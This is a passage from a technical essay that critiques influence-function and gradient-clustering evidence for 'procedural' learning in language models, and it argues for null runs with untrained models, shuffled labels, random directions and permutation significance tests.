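To test this, the researchers wrote 10 control questions for each model that resemble the reasoning questions but need no reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope, with the usual instruction to think step by step. In the smaller model, influence on this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with influence on the real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real slope questions. The shared topic and instruction therefore explain little of the correlation.

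For each group of 20 reasoning questions, the researchers then found the highest correlation between any question in the group and any question of another kind. They counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within the group had a higher correlation.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the cutoff | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 | 0.88 |
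| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues concede that the correlations for linear equations come mainly from something more superficial than procedure. Even for slopes, the cutoff may be too low. It was 0.30 in the larger model, but two control questions that need no procedure correlated at 0.35. One is about a line whose slope is given in the question, and the other is about two bananas on a tree.

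The controls also don't reproduce the layout of the real answers. The answer to a real slope question has several lines of formula and substitution, while the control answers mostly restate a number. Among the real questions, one pair with answers that were identical except for the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair had the same slope and the same steps, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. These are single examples from different models, but they led the researchers to accept that formatting causes part of the effect. Two factual questions that shared only a short answer in quotation marks ("Au" and "maggot") had a correlation of 0.63.

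The researchers also say that the numbers in the answers hardly seem to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers may determine those numbers. If so, the scores mostly reflect how the model learned to write the text around the calculation, including the formula, and perhaps not how it learned to do the arithmetic. A model that has learned to write out the slope formula has learned something procedural, but much less than if it had learned to subtract and divide.

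For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02, and 0.03 for slopes. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model draws on more abstractly related text, but it could also mean that much of each score is noise. The models did share at least six of the 20 slope explanations that the researchers identified by hand, so they agree more at the top of the rankings than the overall correlation suggests.

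### How the documents got their types

The researchers found the slope explanations by reading documents. To describe the top 500 documents for each reasoning question more broadly, they used Command R+, a language model from the same company with about 100 billion weights. They gave it one question and one document at a time and told it to choose keywords "that best describe how the document relates to the question". It could choose any number from a fixed list, add one of its own or answer that there was no relation, and it had to justify each choice with quotations.

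The arithmetic list had 12 entries, including similar operations on similar numbers, code that contains arithmetic, superficial similarities and similar formatting. None of the lists contained the word "procedural". That was the researchers' own term for documents that describe a method or show someone applying it, and they contrasted it with retrieving a stored answer.

The keyword closest to what the hypothesis predicts was "reasoning traces", for documents that set out the steps to an answer. Command R+ applied it to almost every document, so the researchers dropped it. They report no human check of the remaining labels, although they did check by hand the answers that the same model found. Command R+ labelled only the top documents for reasoning questions. Without labels for random documents or for the top documents of the control questions, readers cannot tell how often it would have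 chosen "code that contains arithmetic" for other documents.

The counts give mixed support to the procedural hypothesis. For arithmetic, Command R+ assigned the label for similar operations on other numbers 4,691 times over 10,000 question-document pairs, which fits the hypothesis well. For slopes in the smaller model, it assigned "similar formatting" 4,675 times, compared with 2,490 for mathematics that calculates the slope between two points, 1,633 for code that does so and 2,959 for explanations in words. For linear equations, the most common label, at 13,434, was mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them, which shows notation but no method. Mathematics that solves one had 2,415. Because 13,434 exceeds the number of pairs, some pairs must count more than once, so the tallies cannot be read as shares of documents.

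The researchers also highlight the role of code. Posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that they count as a code source, appeared among the top 50 documents for reasoning 50 to 62 times as often as expected by chance. But code and StackExchange were also overrepresented for the reasoning control questions, and among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers. Code clearly affects these answers, but the result doesn't show that it does so by teaching a method.

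### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Rosser cites this study as showing that fine-tuning mainly instils procedural capabilities, but Ruis and colleagues studied pretraining. They deliberately ignored the fine-tuning data because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly enhances abilities a model already has, which is nearly the opposite of the claim Rosser attributes to them. They used fine-tuned models to generate the answers and compute the gradients for the questions, but every document they ranked came from the pretraining data.

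The two papers also use the word "procedure" differently. For Ruis and colleagues, a procedure is a way of solving one kind of mathematical problem, and influence did not carry over from slope problems to arithmetic. Rosser extends the term to classification, editing and writing code. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses it for artificial data that a simple algorithm generates. There the researchers know the procedure because they wrote it, and they test its effect by training on the data. The paper reports that training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long text from 10 to 98 per cent. That result doesn't support the claim that influential web pages teach procedures.

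*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to the stage that Ruis and colleagues left out. It found that difficult mathematics and easy code were especially useful across the two subjects, and that exploratory passages in long solutions also helped. Difficulty and exploration are properties of the examples, not procedures in Rosser's sense. The study also treated attention as fixed.

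### Challenges to influence scores

In an early challenge, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune two models of seven billion weights each on data with known categories. They then checked whether the most influential example for a test question came from the right category. With 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones, three influence methods picked a harmful example for a harmful answer at most 7.3 per cent of the time in Llama 2. Comparing internal representations of the texts did so 97.7 per cent of the time.

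On simple arithmetic problems of ten types, however, the same influence methods were right in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Representation similarity scored 100 per cent, so the types were easy to tell apart without any information about training. The influence methods' high scores are therefore weak evidence for the procedural reading, even though the types were kinds of calculation. On ten kinds of sentence transformation, which are closer to Rosser's "grammar editing", the influence methods scored between 14 and 54 per cent. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which may do better.

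Sindlinger and colleagues object more directly that Ruis and colleagues did not verify whether high-scoring documents have the property that matters. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences containing a given grammatical construction or fact. They then took the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and looked at which training sentences most influenced its answers. The best method's top 10 contained the right construction up to 86 per cent of the time for phrases such as "there are few", but at most 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself".

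Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains some of what a model needs to learn "the boy hurt himself". Results were worse for facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attributed to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

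These results suggest that a document can rank highly because it shares one element with the question. For a slope question, that element could be the formula, the subtraction or the layout. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and did not test reasoning. Applying their method to slopes would require removing the worked examples from a pretraining set and training again, but the data Ruis and colleagues used is proprietary.

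## Repeating the analysis on untrained models and shuffled labels

Few researchers can retrain a large language model to check one claim, but anyone who can compute gradients for a trained model can also compute them for one that never learned the skill in question. If the same groups appear in both models, they aren't evidence of learning. Researchers have run this kind of check on image classifiers since 2018, and it also applies to gradient patterns, with some complications.

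### Randomised weights and permuted labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods for making maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. The simplest map is a gradient that measures how the score for a class would change with each pixel, whereas a per-example gradient measures how the loss would change with each weight. Many published methods refine this map, and people often judged them by whether the highlighted region looked sensible.

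To test whether the maps depended on learning, the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed substantially. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in any picture without training. They had looked right because they traced the outline of the object in the picture, such as a bird.

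For the label check, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because its training labels were unrelated to the pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same explanation with random diagnoses as with real ones, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

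With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does. The maps from before and after randomization were similar when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class, but the correlation fell almost to zero when they included the sign. Whether the two methods passed depended on the measure of similarity, which is a good reason to choose the measure before running the check.

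The same thing can happen with text. Someone who reads 20 documents from a group found in an untrained network may notice that they all contain sums, because the sums are in the documents whatever the network has learned.

A large change in the null run doesn't always show that the original explanation reflected learning, either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. That added noise could change the explanation by itself.

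### Why an untrained network already groups similar examples

Some similarity between gradients comes from the way networks compute them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights, and $\delta$ is the change in the layer's output that would most quickly lower the loss. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $\delta_i x_j$. For two examples, the cosine similarity of the gradients is therefore

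$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)\times\cos(x_1,x_2)$$

Nothing in this formula requires training. Two examples have similar gradients in this layer whenever they have similar inputs and call for similar corrections.

In an untrained language model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens, the correction at the last layer raises the right token and very slightly lowers each of the others. The corrections for two predictions have a cosine of 1 if the right token is the same and about −0.00002 if it differs. If the inputs to the layer have a cosine of 0.8, the gradients have a cosine of 0.8 for the same token and almost exactly zero for different tokens. Clustering would sort these predictions by their next token, and a reader could name the groups "predicts a comma" or "predicts 'time'".

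The single-token groups that Michaud and colleagues found may partly reflect this. They left the embedding tables out of the gradients, but the effect could remain because the layers below still receive the correction after it passes back through the output table. That signal starts out identical for two predictions with the same correct token. Whether it stays similar further down depends on the network, and in a transformer each gradient sums such products over many positions, so the formula is only a guide. Repeating the analysis on an untrained Pythia model would show how many of the 400 groups appear without any learning.

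Fort and colleagues saw the effect in their untrained image network. Clusters are therefore normal in a random network, and the useful measure is how much training adds. If a group scored 0.64 in a trained model and 0.60 in an untrained one, training would account for only 0.04 of the score.

The null run has to repeat every step of the analysis. For Gradient Atoms, that means re-estimating the curvature, learning 500 new atoms and picking the 20 documents that use each atom most. This selection favours documents that resemble each other, so random sets of 20 documents would be too weak a baseline.

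### The model before fine-tuning

An untrained network is also too weak a baseline when the claim is about fine-tuning. Rosser started from a version of Gemma-3 that could already follow instructions, and presumably could already add small numbers and correct grammar. Its gradients would differ from those of a random network even if the 5,000 documents had taught it nothing. The best null run for isolating what fine-tuning added uses the same documents with the model from just before fine-tuning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides some precedent for this by listing partially trained checkpoints among possible null models.

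| Null run | What it removes | What can still produce groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Everything learned | The network's design and the text itself |
| Training on shuffled answers | The link between questions and answers | Wording, answer format and earlier training |
| Model before fine-tuning | Changes made by fine-tuning | Everything the model had learned before |

It helps to compare the groups' members as well as their scores. Rosser's arithmetic atom appears in 124 of the 5,000 documents. An unrelated atom of the same size in the null run would share about three of those documents by chance (124 × 124 / 5,000). If a null-run atom shared 110, the grouping would have existed before fine-tuning, even if its coherence had changed.

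LoRA makes this comparison harder because it uses the product of each pair of thin matrices, $BA$. In the standard setup, $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so that the model's behaviour is unchanged before training. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ does not affect the output, so every gradient for $A$ is exactly zero. Half of Rosser's 136 modules would therefore contribute nothing to the null run. A fair comparison could restrict both runs to the $B$ matrices, or use gradients for the full weight matrices that LoRA adapts.

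If the groups are the same before and after fine-tuning, they describe how the documents affect the model's weights. A test of accuracy could still show that fine-tuning improved the model's arithmetic, but the groups would add no evidence for it.

A fall in a group's coherence is harder to interpret, because successful learning could cause it. Once a model predicts an example almost perfectly, little of the gradient is left, and the remainder may reflect odd details of that example. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* describes a similar pattern in an image network, where gradient alignment was low at the start, peaked within the first few passes through the data and was low again at the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the peak, so a null run needs several checkpoints, or at least a reason for choosing one.

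### Gradient alignment under random labels

Shuffling the labels removes any real relation between inputs and labels, but a network can still reach a low loss by memorising the examples. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) predicted that adding label noise would make per-example gradients less aligned, because examples with random labels have less in common.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2020), in *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, measured this in two kinds of image network, ResNet and Inception, on the large ImageNet collection and on versions of it with noisy labels. Their measure, m-coherence, is the number of examples in a sample of $m$ that benefit, on average, from a small step along the gradient of any one of them. The count includes the example itself. The formula compares the length of the summed gradient with the lengths of the individual ones:

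$$\text{m-coherence}=\frac{|g_1+\dots+g_m|^2}{|g_1|^2+\dots+|g_m|^2}$$

For the gradients A (3, 4), B (4, 3) and C (−4, 3), the sum is (3, 10), whose squared length is 109. The three squared lengths add up to 75, so m-coherence is 109/75, or about 1.45. Three gradients at right angles would give 1, and three identical gradients would give 3.

When all the gradients have the same length, m-coherence equals 1 plus $(m-1)$ times the average pairwise cosine, so the score Rosser uses can be converted to m-coherence. The arithmetic atom's coherence of 0.643 over 20 documents would correspond to an m-coherence of about 13 if those gradients were equally long.

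Chatterjee and Zielinski found that m-coherence reached the hundreds during training on random labels, whereas it should stay near 1 if a network memorises every label separately. They conclude that large networks find common patterns in the data even when generalisation is impossible. Gradients can therefore align during training without the network learning any real relation between inputs and answers, so the score of a shuffled run has to be measured as a baseline, not assumed to be close to zero.

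However, the result concerns averages over large samples of images, and m-coherence can be high even when gradients are only very slightly aligned. In a sample of 50,000 gradients of equal length, an m-coherence of 300 would mean an average cosine of only 0.006. The result therefore does not show that random labels would produce small, tight groups like Rosser's.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's later paper, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, used a different null run, which kept ImageNet's labels but replaced the images with random noise. For ResNet-50 and a sample of 50,000 images, m-coherence peaked at about 40 with real images and stayed much lower with noise. For AlexNet, an older network, the peak with noise was surprisingly high, though still below the peak with real images.

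A breakdown by layer explained much of this. In AlexNet's first few layers, m-coherence was close to 1 for noise and much higher for real images. In the final layers it was similar for both, and those layers raised the average for the whole network. For Gradient Atoms, this suggests comparing each of the 34 layers with its own null run. The researchers also compared the two datasets at equal loss, because the network took longer to learn the noise. After the same number of steps, a model trained on shuffled data may be at an earlier stage of learning.

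An average over the whole dataset can also hide groups of examples with similar gradients. In the last layer of an untrained classifier, images with the same label have similar gradients, while images with different labels have slightly opposed ones. With many classes, the many small negative cosines between classes can cancel the few large positive cosines within them. So m-coherence can be near 1 at the start of training even when these groups already exist.

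Shuffling labels in fine-tuning data means pairing each instruction with the response from another example. If "What is 17 + 25?" is paired with a poem, the shuffle destroys the topic, the answer format and the calculation together. If it is paired with the answer to a different sum, the example still looks like arithmetic with a short numerical answer, but the answer is wrong. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on the correct sums and another on the swapped ones. If the arithmetic group were equally coherent in both, its coherence would not depend on correct calculation. They would have to fine-tune the second copy on the swapped answers, because swapping them only when computing gradients would show how the original model responds to mistakes.

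### Random baselines for methods that read activations

No one has published a null run for the groups in Gradient Atoms, but researchers have run similar checks on methods that examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. The most similar of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks activations down into a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, much as Rosser does with gradients. People or language models then read the texts in which each direction, usually called a feature, is most active, and give it a name.

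Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model at step 0, before any learning. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings.

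They then used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to describe 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The same model was given each description with texts in which some words were marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. This is a reasonable test of a description, because one that fits only a few examples should fail on others.

Trained and random models often scored similarly. For the largest model, the scores overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, so that no word had a consistent representation. This control scored near chance, so the trained models would have looked very good if it had been the only comparison.

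One difference was that the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The descriptions of the random models' features could be accurate because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A feature can therefore have an accurate name even if training did nothing to produce it, so testing whether names are accurate cannot replace a null run.

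The result does not hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because a meaningful word such as "serendipitous" is rare in the input itself, so even a random network can pass on some sparse structure.

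### Freezing parts of the method

Even when the language model is trained, the structure in an explanation may come from the method that produced it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the part that determines when a feature is active stayed random. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above.

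Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The headline result, that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, holds mainly for the soft-frozen version. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the full method, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits facts by changing features. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. For one type of autoencoder, they explained 58 and 60 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 79 per cent for the soft-frozen version and 85 per cent for the full one. They also scored roughly 0.6 on fact editing.

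Soft-frozen directions are not very random, either. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any learned direction at right angles to the starting one. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the alignment can be about 30 times what chance would produce. The strong results show that small adjustments to random directions are enough to do well on these tests, but not that a method without learning would do equally well.

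The fully frozen baselines still show that good benchmark scores alone cannot rule out features that match a concept by chance. Several of the tests came from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, including one that used a single feature to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article. On that test, one autoencoder with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the full version. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance.

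They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore fit its data fairly well and still miss most of the directions that generated it, especially the rare ones.

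None of these studies used gradients. Gradients depend on the correct answer as well as the input, so a random network might produce more or fewer convincing groups from them. Gradient Atoms also learns only 500 directions from 5,000 documents, which makes chance matches less likely than with a dictionary of 73,728 features but gives the algorithm far less data. The activation results are a reason to run the same checks on gradients, but they don't show how those checks would turn out. The closest equivalent to a frozen dictionary would be a set of random directions in gradient space.

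### A significance test with null runs

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. It found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured many spots, and the analysis had not allowed for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers who explain neural networks make related mistakes, and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Each has a counterpart in gradient analysis:

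- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it. An arithmetic group that disappears when someone draws another 5,000 documents would be an example.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as it would if no sum of a few atoms came close to the gradients.
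- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. One dictionary might divide the documents by task and another by answer length, with no difference in fit.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** The researchers measure one thing and report another, for example by presenting similar gradients as proof of a shared procedure.

Repeated null runs help with estimation error and with much of the mismatch problem. They cannot choose between two dictionaries that fit equally well.

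To turn null runs into a significance test, a researcher first chooses a score, such as the coherence of a group, and a way of producing null models that removes the claimed structure and little else. The researcher then runs the whole analysis on $B$ null models and counts the number, $b$, whose score matches or beats the real one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

If the real model were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ scores, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the real run and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs could justify. With 100 null runs, three of which match or beat the real score, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 19 null runs, $p$ cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05.

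*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes trained on activations from BERT, an early language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer with accuracy well above chance. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better.

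The test measures what the trained network adds to the information a probe can already get from an untrained one. Much of that information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. For example, a probe can learn that "awful" signals a bad review if each word has a consistent representation, even a random one. A trained model can therefore contain the information even when the result is non-significant.

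The third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from a small Pythia model. The null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, so that much was available without the learned layers. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. But the null runs varied so little that even a modest improvement would be highly significant, so researchers should report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

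For a claim about fine-tuning, the model before fine-tuning is only one null model, so $B=1$ and the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. The comparison can still show how much the coherence changed, and repeating it on different samples of documents would show how stable that change is. To get enough null models for a significance test, researchers could fine-tune the original model at least 19 times, shuffling the answers differently each time. Rosser's analysis took about 25 minutes, so 19 repeats would take about eight hours, plus the time for fine-tuning and curvature estimates.

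### Testing hundreds of atoms

Testing many patterns at once produces false positives. If none of 500 atoms reflected learning and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway, about 25 would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0001 for 500 atoms. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching that threshold requires at least 9,999 null runs. At 25 minutes each, they would take about 174 days on the hardware Rosser used.

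The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. A researcher who wants a list of promising atoms may accept a few mistakes, provided that most of the list is right. False discovery rate control limits the expected share of mistakes among the atoms that pass. The best-known method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position $k$ with

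$$\frac{k}{n}\times q$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It finds the last position at which the p-value is at or below this limit, and accepts every atom up to that point.

With 500 atoms and $q=0.05$, the p-value limit is 0.0001 for the first atom, the same as Bonferroni, but 0.0043 for the 43rd. If 43 atoms beat every null run, 232 null runs are enough for all of them to pass, because each has a p-value of 1/233, just below 0.0043. On average, no more than about two of the 43 should be false discoveries. If only five atoms beat every null run, the limit for the fifth is 0.0005, and the researcher needs 1,999 runs. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain favourable ways. This assumption needs checking because when one atom in a dictionary explains more of a document, it leaves less for the others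 to explain.

Each null run also learns its own dictionary, which may have no atom that corresponds to the "arithmetic" atom. One solution is to compare every real atom with the highest-scoring atom in each null run. If the real arithmetic atom scored higher than the best atom in each of 19 null runs, its p-value would be 0.05, already corrected for all 500 tests. This is a strict test for weaker atoms, because they must beat the best atom in each null run. But it would suit Rosser's top five, whose scores are far above most of the others, and it would take hours instead of months.

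### How much a passed test establishes

If an explanation stays the same after its supposed source is removed, it cannot depend on that source. Adebayo and colleagues therefore consider methods that fail their tests unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model. Similarly, a pattern in gradient groups must differ from the pattern in an appropriate null run. A single non-significant result leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't disprove it, because there may have been too few null runs or the scores may have been noisy.

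A pass is less conclusive than a failure, because the group may still have the wrong label. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer sums with a bare number instead of a full sentence, and that this makes the gradients for those documents more alike. The group would then be more coherent than in the untrained network or the model before fine-tuning, possibly at $p=0.0001$. The pattern would be real and would depend on learning, but "answers with a bare number" would describe it better than "simple arithmetic". Swapping answers between sums could expose this mistake, because a model trained on wrong sums would learn the same format. If the group were more coherent with correct sums than with swapped ones, there would be better reason to call it "simple arithmetic". Even then, the result would not show which method of calculation the model had learned, or whether changing the weights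 along that direction would change its answers.

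## Random directions, shuffled checkpoints and repeated training runs

A null run can also keep the trained model and randomise a choice in the analysis. If a method measures learning along particular directions in weight space, those directions are the natural choice to randomise. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra did this for POLCA, which they introduced in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Random directions did nearly as well as POLCA's own at finding a known skill, but much worse at finding sudden drops in loss late in training.

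### How POLCA splits and dates a loss curve

Training changes all the weights at once, so the loss curve for one example combines the effects of many movements. A sharp fall along one direction can disappear in the total. POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) separates these effects. If training changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the first-order estimate of the change in loss on example $x$ is

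$$\Delta L(x)\approx-\sum_{b}(b\cdot g_x)(b\cdot\Delta\theta)$$

Each $b$ has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. $g_x$ is the per-example gradient. The first bracket measures how much a move along $b$ would lower the loss on this example, and the second measures how far training moved along $b$. The minus sign is there because $g_x$ points towards lower loss.

For instance, example C had the gradient (−4, 3). If training changes the two weights by 0.01 and 0.02, the first change raises the loss on C by 0.04 and the second lowers it by 0.06. The exact loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.02.

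The researchers use directions in which the average loss has high curvature. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction of highest curvature that they have not already chosen. They then discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training. They also add a curvature correction to the formula, which changes the clusters only slightly.

For each example and direction, they add up the changes from the start of training to get a curve. They cluster the curves for each direction separately with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out examples that fit none of them. An example can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions.

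To date a sudden drop, they compare the change in a curve $f$ just after step $t$ with the change just before it, and choose the step at which this difference is largest:

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

They set $\Delta$ to 100 steps. They count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its average date falls after step 1,000, when the exact loss had levelled off.

The paper describes the date as the start of the drop, but the printed formula gives the end. Suppose a curve stays at 10 until step 1,000, falls to 2 by step 1,100 and then stays there. The expression equals −8 at step 1,000 and +8 at step 1,100, so the rule gives step 1,100. The researchers may have reversed the sign in their code, and the difference between start and end hardly matters for short drops. A more serious weakness is that the rule returns a date even for a curve that only wobbles, because every curve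 bends most sharply somewhere. A late date is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough unless other directions rarely produce late dates.

### The test on three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small language model, with about 9.5 million weights, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They tested it on 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 predictions, and knew which digits received a carry. Clustering the exact loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they received a carry. In the best cluster, 51.4 per cent of the predictions were carries, compared with 97.3 per cent using POLCA.

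The first figure is close to what position alone would give. If all digits are equally likely, 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster of those two positions would be about 47 per cent carries. The POLCA cluster had a much higher share of carries than that, and it contained about 74 per cent of all carries, excluding those in predictions that HDBSCAN had discarded as outliers.

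The 97.3 per cent is a maximum over all the clusters along up to 50 directions, whereas the exact loss curves were clustered only once. The extra attempts favour POLCA, but luck alone would not produce a figure this high. The researchers required each cluster to have at least 150 members. Among several hundred random sets of 150 drawn from the tens and hundreds digits, the purest would probably contain about 60 per cent carries.

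A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers chose the clustering settings to work well on this task. They also tried several ways of choosing directions and kept the one that performed best on it. The same settings might do worse on a new task.

### What the random and shuffled directions show

The researchers repeated the analysis with two other sets of directions. One set was random. To find the other, they looked for high curvature as before but went through the checkpoints in a random order.

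| Directions | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of all carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| High curvature, checkpoints shuffled | 85.6% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| High curvature, checkpoints in order | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |

Random directions produced a cluster with 90.2 per cent carries. Each curve has hundreds of points, and each point depends on the example's gradient at that moment, so examples whose gradients stay similar throughout training will have similar curves along almost any direction. The result suggests that carries can be recognised from their gradients, but a pure cluster is little evidence that the direction used to find it has anything to do with carrying.

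The timing claim does depend on the directions. Only 3.1 per cent of clusters had late breakthroughs along random directions, compared with 35.5 per cent along the real ones. This is probably in part because the average curve over many random directions is a scaled-down copy of the exact loss curve, which fell early. The difference in timing is the only result that supports the paper's title. An earlier version of the paper compared the three sets on purity alone and concluded that the choice of directions made little difference.

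Random directions are a fairly weak baseline for the timing claim. The researchers computed a new direction every 200 steps, so about 45 of the 50 came from after step 1,000. They chose each direction because the average loss curved sharply along it at that step, which may make a late bend more likely. However, they note that the breakthroughs along a direction are not directly associated with the step at which they computed it. Plotting the breakthrough steps against the computation step for all 50 directions would show whether the selection matters.

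They also warn that the directions of highest curvature often reflect oscillation rather than lasting movement. Their filter removes directions with no overall fall in loss, but training can still oscillate along a direction that passes. The dating rule has no minimum size for a drop, so oscillation could produce some of the late dates.

The shuffle changes only the order in which the algorithm looks at checkpoints while choosing directions. The loss curves keep their true order, and the directions still come from the same models, so the shuffled and ordered directions may cover much the same part of weight space. Putting the checkpoints in order raised the share of late breakthroughs by only 5.1 percentage points, about as much as adding the curvature correction, which raised it from 30.7 to 35.5 per cent. The order in which the algorithm looks for directions therefore seems to matter little.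 The experiment cannot show whether the order in which the model learned its skills matters.

These comparisons give one figure for each set of directions, with no measure of how much it varies over repeated draws. Random directions produced a purer cluster than the shuffled ones, which may be due to chance. I trust the tenfold gap in late breakthroughs much more than a difference of five or seven points.

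Kangaslahti and colleagues report no comparison with random or shuffled directions for English text. They trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and found clusters such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, with drops while the exact loss was smooth. The arithmetic results suggest that similar clusters might also appear along random directions, but the late drops might not. The comparison would take little compute because random directions need no curvature calculation.

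### Why a random path can look organised

POLCA's curves are running sums, and running sums of noise can look orderly. Researchers met this problem when they began to plot the path of a network's weights during training. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and found that the first two components captured most of the variation. This result alone doesn't show that training follows a simple path, because accumulated noise could produce it too.

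Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path with no purpose at all has the same property. In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction from the last position. They proved that, for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component $k$ captures a share of the variation equal to

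$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

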